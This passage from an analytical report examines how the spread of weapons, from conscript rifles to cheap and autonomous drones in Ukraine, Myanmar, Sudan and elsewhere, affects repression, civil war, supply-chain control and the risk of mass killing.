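Much of this buying had little to do with protesters. Governments took up a new weapon about seven years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it within ten years of its introduction. The difference fell to about three years once Hariri and Wingender allowed for wars, income, military resources and lasting differences between countries. After those adjustments, only a neighbour's purchase and a recent war still had a clear effect. Governments had good reason to worry about falling behind. Between 1816 and 2007, states that started a war won 89% of the time if they had the better arms and 50% if they had the worse ones.

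A government that buys weapons to deter a neighbour can also use them at home. During the Arab Spring of 2011, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters and tanks rolled through Cairo. The history of conventional arms gives some statistical support to Amodei's fear that countries could deter one another while each repressed its own people.

Hariri and Wingender recorded only what governments had, and weighted every technology equally. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether Orwell's cheap rifles had a different effect from his expensive tanks, or whether a well-armed public would have fared better against the same regime. But the dates of adoption are evidence against the hope that a cheap weapon will give citizens a lasting lead over the state. Prussia's breech-loading rifle proved effective in wars against Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870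 only a few states were without one. Russia adopted a new rifle in 1891 and produced two million within five years, enough for its whole army. A government can re-equip all its soldiers with one decision, while citizens must each find, buy and learn to use a new weapon.

### What conscripts got in return

Cheap rifles also gave rulers a reason to call up huge numbers of their subjects, who might then demand something for their service. Conscription did help men win the vote, but only in wartime. In countries where some men still could not vote, the predicted chance of an extension of male suffrage in a given year was as follows:

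| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only 47 extensions lie behind these percentages, so a few unusual cases could shift them. But conscription had no similar effect on votes for women, whom armies did not conscript in large numbers. This makes it more likely that governments were paying for military service, and less likely that war simply made them more generous. Britain introduced conscription during the First World War and removed the property requirement for male voters in 1918. (It also gave many women over 30 the vote, largely in recognition of their part in the war effort.)

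Conscripts got little else in return. Conscription did not make an authoritarian country more likely to become a democracy, even just after a war, when many trained soldiers were coming home. It did not protect elected governments from coups either. Argentina had conscription when its armed forces seized power in 1930, 1955 and 1976. French conscripts helped defeat a revolt by some of their generals in the early 1960s, but this seems to have been an exception. Professional officers run a conscript army, and ordinary soldiers find it hard to organise a joint refusal of orders.

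Smith and Craycraft both argue that mass infantry gave the public power over its rulers. These results support that claim only in part. Men gained the vote when a government needed them to risk their lives, and having a rifle and a uniform was not enough. Governments with autonomous weapons would need people to take that risk less often.

### Armed and unarmed uprisings

If guns in private hands restrain rulers, armed movements ought to have a good record against them. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of the 323 campaigns aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or create a separate state. Chenoweth and Stephan concluded that the nonviolent ones had been more than twice as effective. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the record to 2019,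 by which time 565 campaigns had ended:

| Result | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

A campaign generally counted as a success if it overthrew the government or won independence within a year of its peak. Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded.

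Chenoweth attributes the nonviolent advantage to size. Unarmed movements attract more people from more parts of society, which makes soldiers, business owners or trade unions more likely to stop cooperating with the regime. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. Movements have since become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements explain more of the recent decline in their success than changes in the regimes do. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, a 2026 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives more weight to how regimes have adapted their repression. Hariri and Wingender's results on protest also suggest that changes in the regimes matter.

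Other researchers doubt that the nonviolent advantage is as large as it looks. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the estimates from the book's eight main statistical models but found that in three of them nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own. He also suspected that the data were missing many failed protest movements, since a failed guerrilla war attracts more attention than a failed protest. An earlier search in South America had found 13 missing campaigns, 11 of them nonviolent, and only three of those 11 had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had missed some cases, but noted that the search may have used different criteria. When Dworschak simulated such gaps, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

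In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reported that the book had misstated some results and that other results changed under modest, reasonable adjustments to the models. They concluded that the data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August 2026 working paper by both of them, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

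The dispute has limited bearing on the argument about armed citizens, which needs evidence that weapons improve a movement's chances. Crabtree and Holbein say explicitly that they have not found that nonviolence backfires. If the critics are right, violent and nonviolent methods may be about equally effective, which would still give people little reason to prefer guns.

However, success rates cannot show whether guns help. People often take up arms because the regime is already shooting at them, and a regime like that is hard to defeat by any method. The data also leave out deterrence. If a government holds back because it fears an armed population, there may be no campaign to record.

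Armed resistance has had mixed results in recent years. Rebels brought down the Assad regime in Syria, although Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, warns that most rebel victories lead to authoritarian government. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, protesters turned to ethnic armed organisations for weapons and training, but five years later the war seemed to be moving in the army's favour. Youth-led protests, by contrast, toppled governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar. Armed resistance had a better record during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union funded and armed dozens of rebel groups. Some of that success may therefore have been due to foreign support, which guns in private hands would not replace.

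The effect of private gun ownership on repression is even harder to isolate. A government that fears its people may disarm them, so low ownership can be a result of repression as well as a cause. Yemen is one of the most heavily armed societies in the world, and Ali Abdullah Saleh held power there for more than thirty years. Armed tribes limited his government's authority outside the cities, but he gave up the presidency only after mass protests in 2011 and the defection of a leading general. Within a few years the country was in a civil war. Widespread gun ownership seems to have made Yemen hard to govern, but it doesn't seem to have made the government accountable to the public.

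### Cheap guns and killing

Armed uprisings are also much deadlier than unarmed ones. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's research, reports that 68% of violent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 met with mass killings, compared with 23% of nonviolent ones. Chenoweth and Shay found far fewer deaths per head in nonviolent campaigns in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*. Some of this gap probably reflects the kind of regime that drives people to take up arms, but an armed opposition gives soldiers more reason to shoot and the government an easier excuse for a massacre.

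In *Weaponomics* (2007), Phillip Killicoat used the price of Kalashnikov assault rifles to study the supply of guns. He collected prices from many countries for 1986 to 2005 and added them to a standard statistical model of civil war. Countries where the rifles were cheaper had a higher risk of war, even after he allowed for other known risks. Cause and effect are difficult to separate, because war can itself raise prices by increasing demand or lower them by bringing in more weapons. A weak government may also lead to both cheap rifles and war if it cannot stop smugglers or rebels. Killicoat's price data were patchy, because nobody publishes prices for illegal rifles.

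A change in American law provides a cleaner test. When the federal ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons expired in 2004, these guns became easier to buy in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, while California kept its own ban. *Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) compared Mexican municipalities near California with those near the other three states. After the federal ban expired, killings rose more near those three states, by roughly 240 deaths a year across the border region. Gun killings and seizures of guns from criminals rose there too.

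Something else could have happened near Texas but not near California in the same years, such as a fight between drug cartels. Dube and her colleagues limited this problem by ending their study in 2006, before the Mexican government's military campaign against the cartels had much effect. They also found that the extra guns increased violence most where local elections had recently become more competitive, especially in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. They attribute this to new politicians upsetting old understandings between officials and traffickers.

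### Where looted weapons went

Albania and Libya both lost control of their arsenals quickly. In early 1997, pyramid schemes holding the savings of much of Albania's population collapsed. Protests grew into a revolt, soldiers deserted, and crowds emptied the army's depots. Estimates of the number of weapons taken start at about half a million, in a country of just over three million people. About 2,000 people died in the disorder. President Sali Berisha had to accept an early election, lost it and resigned.

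Albania is one of the better examples of an armed public helping to remove a leader, but the army had already fallen apart, and people could take the guns because soldiers had deserted. The deaths are also hard to attribute to the guns alone, because the police and courts had stopped working at the same time. Many of the rifles then crossed the border into Kosovo, where the Kosovo Liberation Army used them in its war against Serbian forces in 1998 and 1999. Years of collection programmes in Albania recovered only some of the weapons taken.

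Libya's stocks included heavier weapons, such as mortars, vehicle-mounted machine guns and portable anti-aircraft missiles. Rebels and militias seized them during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. United Nations investigators later looked into transfers to at least a dozen countries, and weapons turned up as far away as Syria. The consequences were worst in Mali. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi returned there with their weapons and began a rebellion in January 2012. In March, Malian soldiers angry about the government's handling of the war overthrew the president. Jihadist groups then took control of the north.

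Tuareg groups had rebelled in Mali several times before without Libya's arsenal, so the weapons probably strengthened the revolt more than they caused it. The fighters also brought home military experience. Still, probably few of the Libyans who broke open a depot to fight Gaddafi intended to arm a war in Mali. People who spread weapons have little control over who gets them next.

### From rifles to autonomous drones

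Several of these patterns do not depend on how a gun works, and they are likely to recur with autonomous weapons. Governments copy a successful weapon quickly, partly because they fear their neighbours, and they can later use it at home. When a state collapses, its weapons spread across borders. Extra weapons do the most damage where people already have a reason to fight. Hariri and Wingender have added armed drones to their latest data, but it is too early in the spread of drones to measure their effect on democracy in the same way.

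The biggest difference between rifles and autonomous weapons is that a rifle needs a person to fire it. The Small Arms Survey estimates that armies own about 1.4 firearms per member. They have little reason to own many more, because a soldier cannot usefully fire two rifles at once. The same limit applied to the rifles looted in Albania. A gang that collected 10,000 of them would still have needed 10,000 people willing to fight, and anyone who could recruit that many would have had some kind of following. A group that captured 10,000 autonomous drones, along with the software to run them, might need only a small crew.

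Half a million looted rifles gave some power to a very large number of Albanians, who disagreed with one another and mostly kept the guns at home. A group that captured a depot of as many autonomous drones, along with its control system, could gain overwhelming power. The danger would then come from the concentration of power as well as the spread of weapons, and it could arise within days.

Drones don't last as long as rifles. A well-kept Kalashnikov works for decades, so weapons left over from one war can be used in the next. An FPV drone usually destroys itself in its first attack. Batteries wear out in storage, and guidance software can become useless when an enemy changes its jamming or camouflage. A stolen stock of drones would therefore be most dangerous soon after the theft, and if a country stopped acquiring drones, its stock would probably shrink much faster than a stock of rifles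 would. Copied software would outlast the drones, since thieves could install it in new machines.

Software also offers a means of control that rifles lack. A stolen rifle fires for anyone who has ammunition, but a manufacturer can build a drone that will not launch without an authorised code, or one that stops working if it misses an update. Such locks might have made much of Libya's arsenal useless in Mali, provided the thieves could not replace the software. But the locks would also give whoever issues the codes power over every drone in the stock, so they would protect citizens poorly if the issuer were the government those citizens fear.

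## What cheap drones have changed in Ukraine and other wars

Small armed drones have spread much faster than rifles did. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, drones caused less than 10% of losses. By 2025 they caused about 80%, according to estimates from the French Institute of International Relations cited in thepublic.info's *Reuters analytics*. People still pilot nearly all short-range drones, so the war is better evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones.

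### Production, prices and casualties

Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to present their drones as numerous and effective. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aiming for 20 million. Estimates for FPV drones alone differ. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, expected 6 to 7 million in 2026. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the number at 8 to 9 million in an interview reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. The Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 by February 2027, a number Ukraine makes in under two weeks.

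The main estimate of Russian production comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which believes that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, RBC-Ukraine reports. Russia seems to use about half that many. According to Euromaidan Press, it launched 301,000 in June 2026, a pace of 3.6 million a year, and Ukraine launched about 50% more. The rest of Russia's drones may go into training and storage or fail before launch, or the estimate may be too high.

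In July 2026, a $400 FPV drone destroyed a Russian helicopter worth $19 million, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). The price of the helicopter would buy 47,500 such drones, but most FPV drones miss. The Decoder, citing a CSIS report, gives a hit rate of 10 to 20% for ordinary FPV drones and 70 to 80% for those with autonomous navigation. At $400 per drone, a hit costs $2,000 to $4,000 on average with ordinary drones and less than $600 with autonomous navigation, excluding the extra software and hardware it requires.

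The Constitution Protection Bureau, one of Latvia's intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that drones cause 70 to 80% of the killed and wounded on each side of the war in Ukraine. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, gives the same range for Russian casualties.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) gives a much more detailed count, in which Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026. Units record each hit on video, and officials at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check the footage. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. The footage also may not show how badly a soldier was hurt.

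The ministry counted 27,072 casualties from drones in June, and Euromaidan Press put total Russian losses that month at about 39,300. By these figures, drones caused roughly 69% of the losses, which is close to the Latvian and Polish estimates and well below the "up to 90%" that Euromaidan Press attributes to FPV drones.

Using more drones has not led to more casualties in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones hit 105,800 targets in January and 200,218 in June, the Kyiv Independent (2026) reported from ministry figures, but the ministry's casualty count was slightly lower in June. Many of the extra hits were presumably on vehicles, equipment and other drones, and soldiers have learned to hide and disperse. If Ukraine launched about 450,000 FPV drones in June, it used roughly 17 for each Russian it killed or wounded with any kind of drone. At that rate, 10,000 drones would cause about 600 casualties.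 An unprepared crowd would be a far easier target, so this ratio is a poor guide to what the same drones could do to civilians.

### Hundreds of buyers under one command

Volunteers and charities bought many of the small drones that Ukraine used early in the war. The government later kept some of the freedom of that arrangement by letting combat units choose drones from an online catalogue, DOT-Chain Defence, while a state procurement agency signs the contracts and pays the makers. The system began in July 2025 with 12 units and a few dozen FPV models. After a year, 486 units were using it and had received 1.2 million drones, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026). h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports that by November the catalogue listed more than 1,800 products from 300 Ukrainian makers.

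A second marketplace, run by Brave1, accepts the points that units earn for verified hits. Soldiers ordered more than 590,000 drones there in the first nine months of 2026.

The greatest gain is speed. Delivery used to take months, but a product in stock now arrives in about eight days. Speed matters because a drone that works in spring may be useless by summer if the enemy changes its jamming frequencies. A unit can stop ordering a model that no longer works, so its maker has to improve it or lose business. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had approved 650 new drone models by September 2026, according to its *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). Russia would also find 300 makers harder to bomb than a few large factories.

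Using hundreds of drone models makes supply and training harder, because they need different spare parts, batteries and instruction. CSIS has also criticised the way each manufacturer supplies its own control software. The points system favours units that already hit many targets, which may leave those in quiet or badly supplied sectors further behind. Dispersed buying also gives more officials a chance to steal. In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies accused a member of parliament, local officials and National Guard officers of a scheme to buy drones and jammers at inflated prices in return for kickbacks of up to 30% of the contract value.

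Most purchasing remains centralised. Only one in five of the drones that the state agency buys goes through DOT-Chain, according to *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine’s online arms store for front-line units didn’t exist* (Mukhina, 2026). By October 2026 the agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Those are deliveries to one buyer, so national output may have grown more slowly if the agency was replacing purchases by charities and units.

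Ukraine has spread drone development and purchasing among hundreds of organisations, but this has not created hundreds of independent holders, because the units answer to one military command. A brigade that rebelled could not expect the agency to keep paying for its drones. However, authority over individual strikes has moved down the chain of command. OSW describes a "drastic shortening of the command chain", because the units in the combat zone operate the drones themselves. Fewer people now have to agree before a weapon is used, so authority over each strike is less divided.

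### Why jamming leads towards autonomy

An FPV drone needs one radio link to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Near the target, the drone is usually close to the jammer and far from the pilot, so the noise drowns out the pilot's signal when the pilot most needs to steer. Hills and buildings can also block the links as the drone descends.

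A drone that must finish the attack without its pilot has to take over several tasks:

1. It has to navigate. Jamming also affects satellite positioning, so the drone may compare the ground below with stored images of the terrain.
2. It has to recognise a target, using software trained on pictures of vehicles, people or structures. Automatic recognition now works at distances of up to two kilometres, according to The Decoder.
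3. It has to steer into the target and detonate.

A drone that can do all of this no longer needs an antenna, so an enemy has no link to jam and no radio signal to detect. *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes the general point that jamming both disrupts uncrewed systems and drives innovation in them.

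In most automated attacks in Ukraine, a pilot has picked the target and the software has only completed the dive. Jamming requires the software to choose a target only if the link fails before anyone has seen one. The software also has to choose if there was never a link.

Armies can also avoid jamming without autonomy. Some drones unwind a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that 231 of the 650 models the country had approved by September 2026 used fibre. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. An army short of people therefore has a reason to automate even where fibre works.

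### Two autonomous attacks

CSIS found that nobody had yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but reports in June and August 2026 cast doubt on that. The first was about a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the test to New Scientist: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*).

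In this account of what was apparently a single test, people chose the area and the time and told the software to attack anything there. The software then selected what to hit, with nobody watching. Piloted drones inspected the area later, and those involved concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The software may have selected the soldiers, or the truck with the soldiers in or beside it. The account comes mainly from a manufacturer with an interest in showing that its product works, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

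The second attack has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage of drones from the attacks on the city contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that determined which kinds of target the drone would attack.

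Russian operators had directed the drone to a particular gas station, where the software was supposed to find a target, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby before reaching a target. The operators had chosen to attack a civilian site and left the exact point of impact to the software, but apparently neither selected the three people who died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim".

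If these accounts are right, both drones count as autonomous weapons under the standard that the chair of the UN expert group set out in September 2026, because each had to pick a target that no person had specified. But the Zaporizhzhia evidence comes from one side of the war. The reporters photographed computers inside two other drones, and their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The lack of an antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence of how the software chose its target. For that, outsiders depend on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code.

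Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. Even with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, a drone is cheap enough for either army to buy in large numbers.

### Do cheap drones favour the weaker side?

Ukraine has fewer soldiers and less money than Russia, and drones have helped it hold out. The Constitution Protection Bureau estimates that Russia gained only about 0.4 to 0.7% of Ukraine's territory during 2025, while more than 25,000 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded each month. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers at the start of the war and now have two to four, because drones find and attack larger groups.

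Drones also let Ukraine risk fewer of its own people. In 2026 its forces captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones. IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* notes, however, that people controlled the machines and that infantry were still essential for holding the ground.

Ukraine is a poor example of a weak combatant, however, because it has a state, an arms industry and rich allies. It signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, a sum that no guerrilla movement could raise, and Germany alone paid for 50,000 drones from the maker of the drone that hit the helicopter. Ukraine is also the defender, and drones may make it harder for either side to advance. The Constitution Protection Bureau thinks that drones have made a major breakthrough by either army less likely.

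Russia has adapted well. In 2024 it became the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale and set up Rubikon, an elite drone organisation that hunts Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. Ukraine encourages many small firms to experiment, whereas Russia tends to pick designs that work and produce them in bulk. Ukraine's method has produced more variety but no lasting monopoly on anything important. If the estimates for 2026 are right, the two countries are building similar numbers of FPV drones, and Ukraine's 1.5-to-1 advantage in launches is useful but not decisive.

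Russia's advantage in resources is clearer in long-range attacks. It launched an average of 85 Shahed-type drones a day in January 2025 and 170 to 190 a day that November. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated these attacks in 2026 with both conventional and faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his forces were shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones, but that the remaining 20% left them in a "bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000.

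### How Myanmar's army caught up

Myanmar is a better test because the weaker side went on the attack. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups bought commercial quadcopters and farm drones, 3D-printed some of the parts and dropped small bombs on army outposts. The army had jets and artillery but few small drones and few defenses against them.

In October 2023 three ethnic armed organisations began Operation 1027, an offensive in Myanmar's northern Shan State, and made heavy use of drones. They captured more than a hundred outposts within weeks and in August 2024 took Lashio, the seat of one of the army's regional commands. They also had thousands of experienced fighters, and China, angry about online scam centres along its border, did little at first to restrain them. Drones were less useful against the well-protected capital, Naypyidaw. The resistance sent about 30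 there in April 2024, and they did little damage.

The army then copied its opponents, buying Chinese commercial drones and jammers in large numbers and forming its own drone units. Its small drones could find targets for aircraft and heavy artillery, which most resistance groups lacked. As a government, it could also buy from foreign suppliers, while the resistance had to smuggle drones and parts past increasingly strict Chinese export rules. The army regained Lashio in April 2025 under an agreement that China brokered, and retook the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw that October.

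Drones don't explain all of this reversal. The army also began conscripting young people in 2024, and China pressed the ethnic armies hard to stop fighting. But the resistance's technical lead lasted only about three years. Cheap drones gave the rebels an advantage while the army ignored them, and that advantage shrank sharply once both sides had them. Governments had also been quick to catch up with the rifle.

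### Other armed groups

Armed drones are spreading well beyond these two wars. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. What a group can do with drones depends heavily on whether it has a state supplier.

The Houthis, who control the most populous part of Yemen, have had Iranian weapon parts and designs for years. Between November 2023 and July 2025 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles, drones and explosive boats, and sank four. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa to avoid the attacks. A movement with a small budget disrupted one of the world's main trade routes, but it had a foreign sponsor, and it collected taxes and ran ministries much as a state does.

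In Sudan, both sides in the civil war that began in April 2023 have foreign-made long-range drones. The army has used Turkish and Iranian models. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly arming the opposing Rapid Support Forces, though it denies this. The group's drones struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, for several days in May 2025. That September, a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people.

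In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, governments got drones first, buying them from Turkey. Mali's army used them in November 2023 when it retook Kidal, a town that Tuareg rebels had held for about a decade. Jihadist and Tuareg fighters have since carried out dozens of attacks with cheap commercial drones. The attacks have killed soldiers and frightened garrisons, but the fighters' drones have less range and carry smaller payloads than the army's aircraft.

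Criminal groups have also been quick to adopt drones. Mexico's defence ministry counted five drone attacks by such groups in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. Colombian officials said a drone attack brought down a police helicopter in August 2025, killing at least 12 officers. These gangs have used drones to kill rivals, drive villagers from their homes and keep the police away. This makes them more powerful locally at the expense of residents, though none has used drones to overthrow a government.

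### Where control stays concentrated

Almost anyone can assemble an FPV drone, but very few countries or companies make everything that goes into one. Drone forces depend on several inputs, and suppliers control some much more tightly than others.

| Input | Where control is concentrated | How easily users can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets for motors | China makes about nine-tenths of the strongest type | With difficulty, if they need millions |
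| Battery cells | China makes more than three-quarters of lithium-ion cells | With difficulty, and usually at a higher price |
| Targeting chips | A few designers, such as Nvidia, and a few factories in East Asia | Easily in small numbers, through resale |
| Satellite links | SpaceX, the US company that runs Starlink | Only with slower or more expensive services |
| Targeting software | Armies and companies with large collections of battlefield video | Easily, once someone has copied a trained model |

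A gang that wants a hundred drones can buy them in a shop, but a country that wants millions needs a steady supply of motor magnets, which China could interrupt. A typical FPV drone has four motors, each with its own set of magnets, so 8 million drones need 32 million sets. China has restricted exports of drone parts since 2023, but Ukraine has bought through intermediaries and begun to make more parts itself, and its output has kept rising. The restrictions have been a nuisance so far, but a complete ban on magnets would be harder to work around.

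Chips are difficult to control because an attacker needs so few. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputer in Russia, but Russians can get it through resale markets, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). A very leaky embargo cannot stop an army from building a few dozen drones with these computers, though it could make building several million harder.

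A satellite company's power is more immediate, since it can cut off a user within minutes. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink near Crimea for an attack by explosive boats. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to block terminals not on an approved list, which disrupted Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. A private company that holds none of the weapons can therefore block some attacks. Short-range FPV drones can fly without satellites, and a fully autonomous drone needs no link at all, so greater autonomy would weaken that power.

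Control of targeting software starts out concentrated, because the software requires a great deal of training data. Ukraine records its drone hits on video in the Delta system, and no country at peace can collect anything similar. According to Powers, Britain has signed an agreement for access to Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. But a trained model can leak whenever a drone fails to explode. Ukrainian experts could read the images and code on the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia, and a hostile group could do the same. AI models may also reduce the skill needed to write such software, and Anthropic has said that Russian developers used AI to build software for attack drones.

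The inputs that are hardest to replace are therefore physical ones that matter most to very large forces. Suppliers can do something to limit who builds an army of drones, but very little to stop a small group from building enough for a massacre. Their control therefore protects better against conquest by a newcomer than against terrorism. It also leaves the governments that control the supply, above all China's, in a stronger position than everyone else.

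### Pilots who attack civilians

Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would require a person to approve each strike, but Russian drone crews have shown that a person can approve the murder of civilians. FPV pilots watch a live video feed as they attack, according to the Institute for the Study of War, so they can often see whether they are chasing a soldier or a civilian on a bicycle. In the Kherson region, Russian pilots have hunted civilians so regularly that people call it a "human safari". A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that these attacks were deliberate and amounted to crimes against humanity.

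Drones killed at least 1,376 civilians in the war in 2025 and wounded at least 10,089, more than all other weapons combined, according to figures in UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians*. These figures include long-range drones, which mostly fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that short-range drones account for more than a quarter of the civilian casualties that United Nations monitors have confirmed, and for a larger share near the front. Pilots may have hit some of these people by mistake, since a small camera does not always show who is in a car.

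The weaker side in a war can also use drones against civilians. In August 2024, drones and artillery killed scores of Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, as they tried to flee western Myanmar to Bangladesh. Several survivors blamed the Arakan Army, one of the groups fighting the military government, but it denied responsibility.

These killings weaken the hope that human operators will refuse cruel orders. Unlike the soldiers in Dhaka in 2024, the pilots in Kherson attack people across a river whom their government calls enemies, from a hiding place miles away. But attack figures don't include the pilots who turned away from a civilian or ignored an order, so they do not prove that human control is worthless. Crew members are also possible witnesses. Pilots' videos have helped investigators establish what happened in Kherson, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that after a jammed autonomous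 mission, nobody can verify what the drone detected or attacked.

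## How more holders raise the chance of deliberate mass killing

Russian drone pilots who attack civilians in Kherson usually kill one or a few people at a time, because every drone needs a crew. Larger massacres have generally needed many more participants. The organisers of the 1994 Rwandan genocide relied on well over a hundred thousand of their fellow citizens to carry it out. Willing killers are sometimes easy to find, but most people who want to commit mass murder cannot recruit them. If autonomous weapons did the killing, each new holder would be one more party that could decide on and carry out a massacre alone.

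### Are autonomous drones weapons of mass destruction?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, drew attention to this danger in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill their victims. Its argument depends on how many people it takes to kill a large number of others. With guns, tanks or piloted aircraft, deaths rise roughly in step with the number of people doing the killing. With a nuclear bomb, a very small group can destroy a city. Autonomous drones would be closer to the bomb. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind the film, said they turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want", a remark quoted by Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

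Drones could also select which people to kill, which a bomb cannot do. In a passage reprinted by War on the Rocks, Max Tegmark, one of the Institute's founders, imagined a weapon that would kill "only a prescribed category of people" and leave everything else unscathed. A government that wanted a territory without its inhabitants might be more willing to use such a weapon than a nuclear one. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) find a strong case for calling drones weapons of mass destruction, and add that they would be safer to transport and harder to detect than most weapons of that kind.

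Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, examined the label more systematically by asking what separates nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from the rest. He settled on three criteria, which were the amount of harm they do, their inability to spare civilians and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation. Drones kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, so they don't meet the third. In his view, armed, fully autonomous swarms meet the other two, because a large enough swarm could reach any casualty threshold and the software of 2020 could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer holding a rifle. Kallenborn's talk *Swarms of Mass Destruction* compares their potential to that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear ones.

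By itself, the point about thresholds also applies to artillery, since enough shells could reach any threshold. Drones differ because nobody would have to recruit thousands of gunners. If better software lets drones distinguish soldiers from civilians, Kallenborn's moral objection weakens but Tegmark's fear grows, because software that can recognise soldiers could probably also recognise members of an ethnic group. Kallenborn shares that fear and warns that some governments may want swarms for genocide.

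### Payload, logistics and the missing attack

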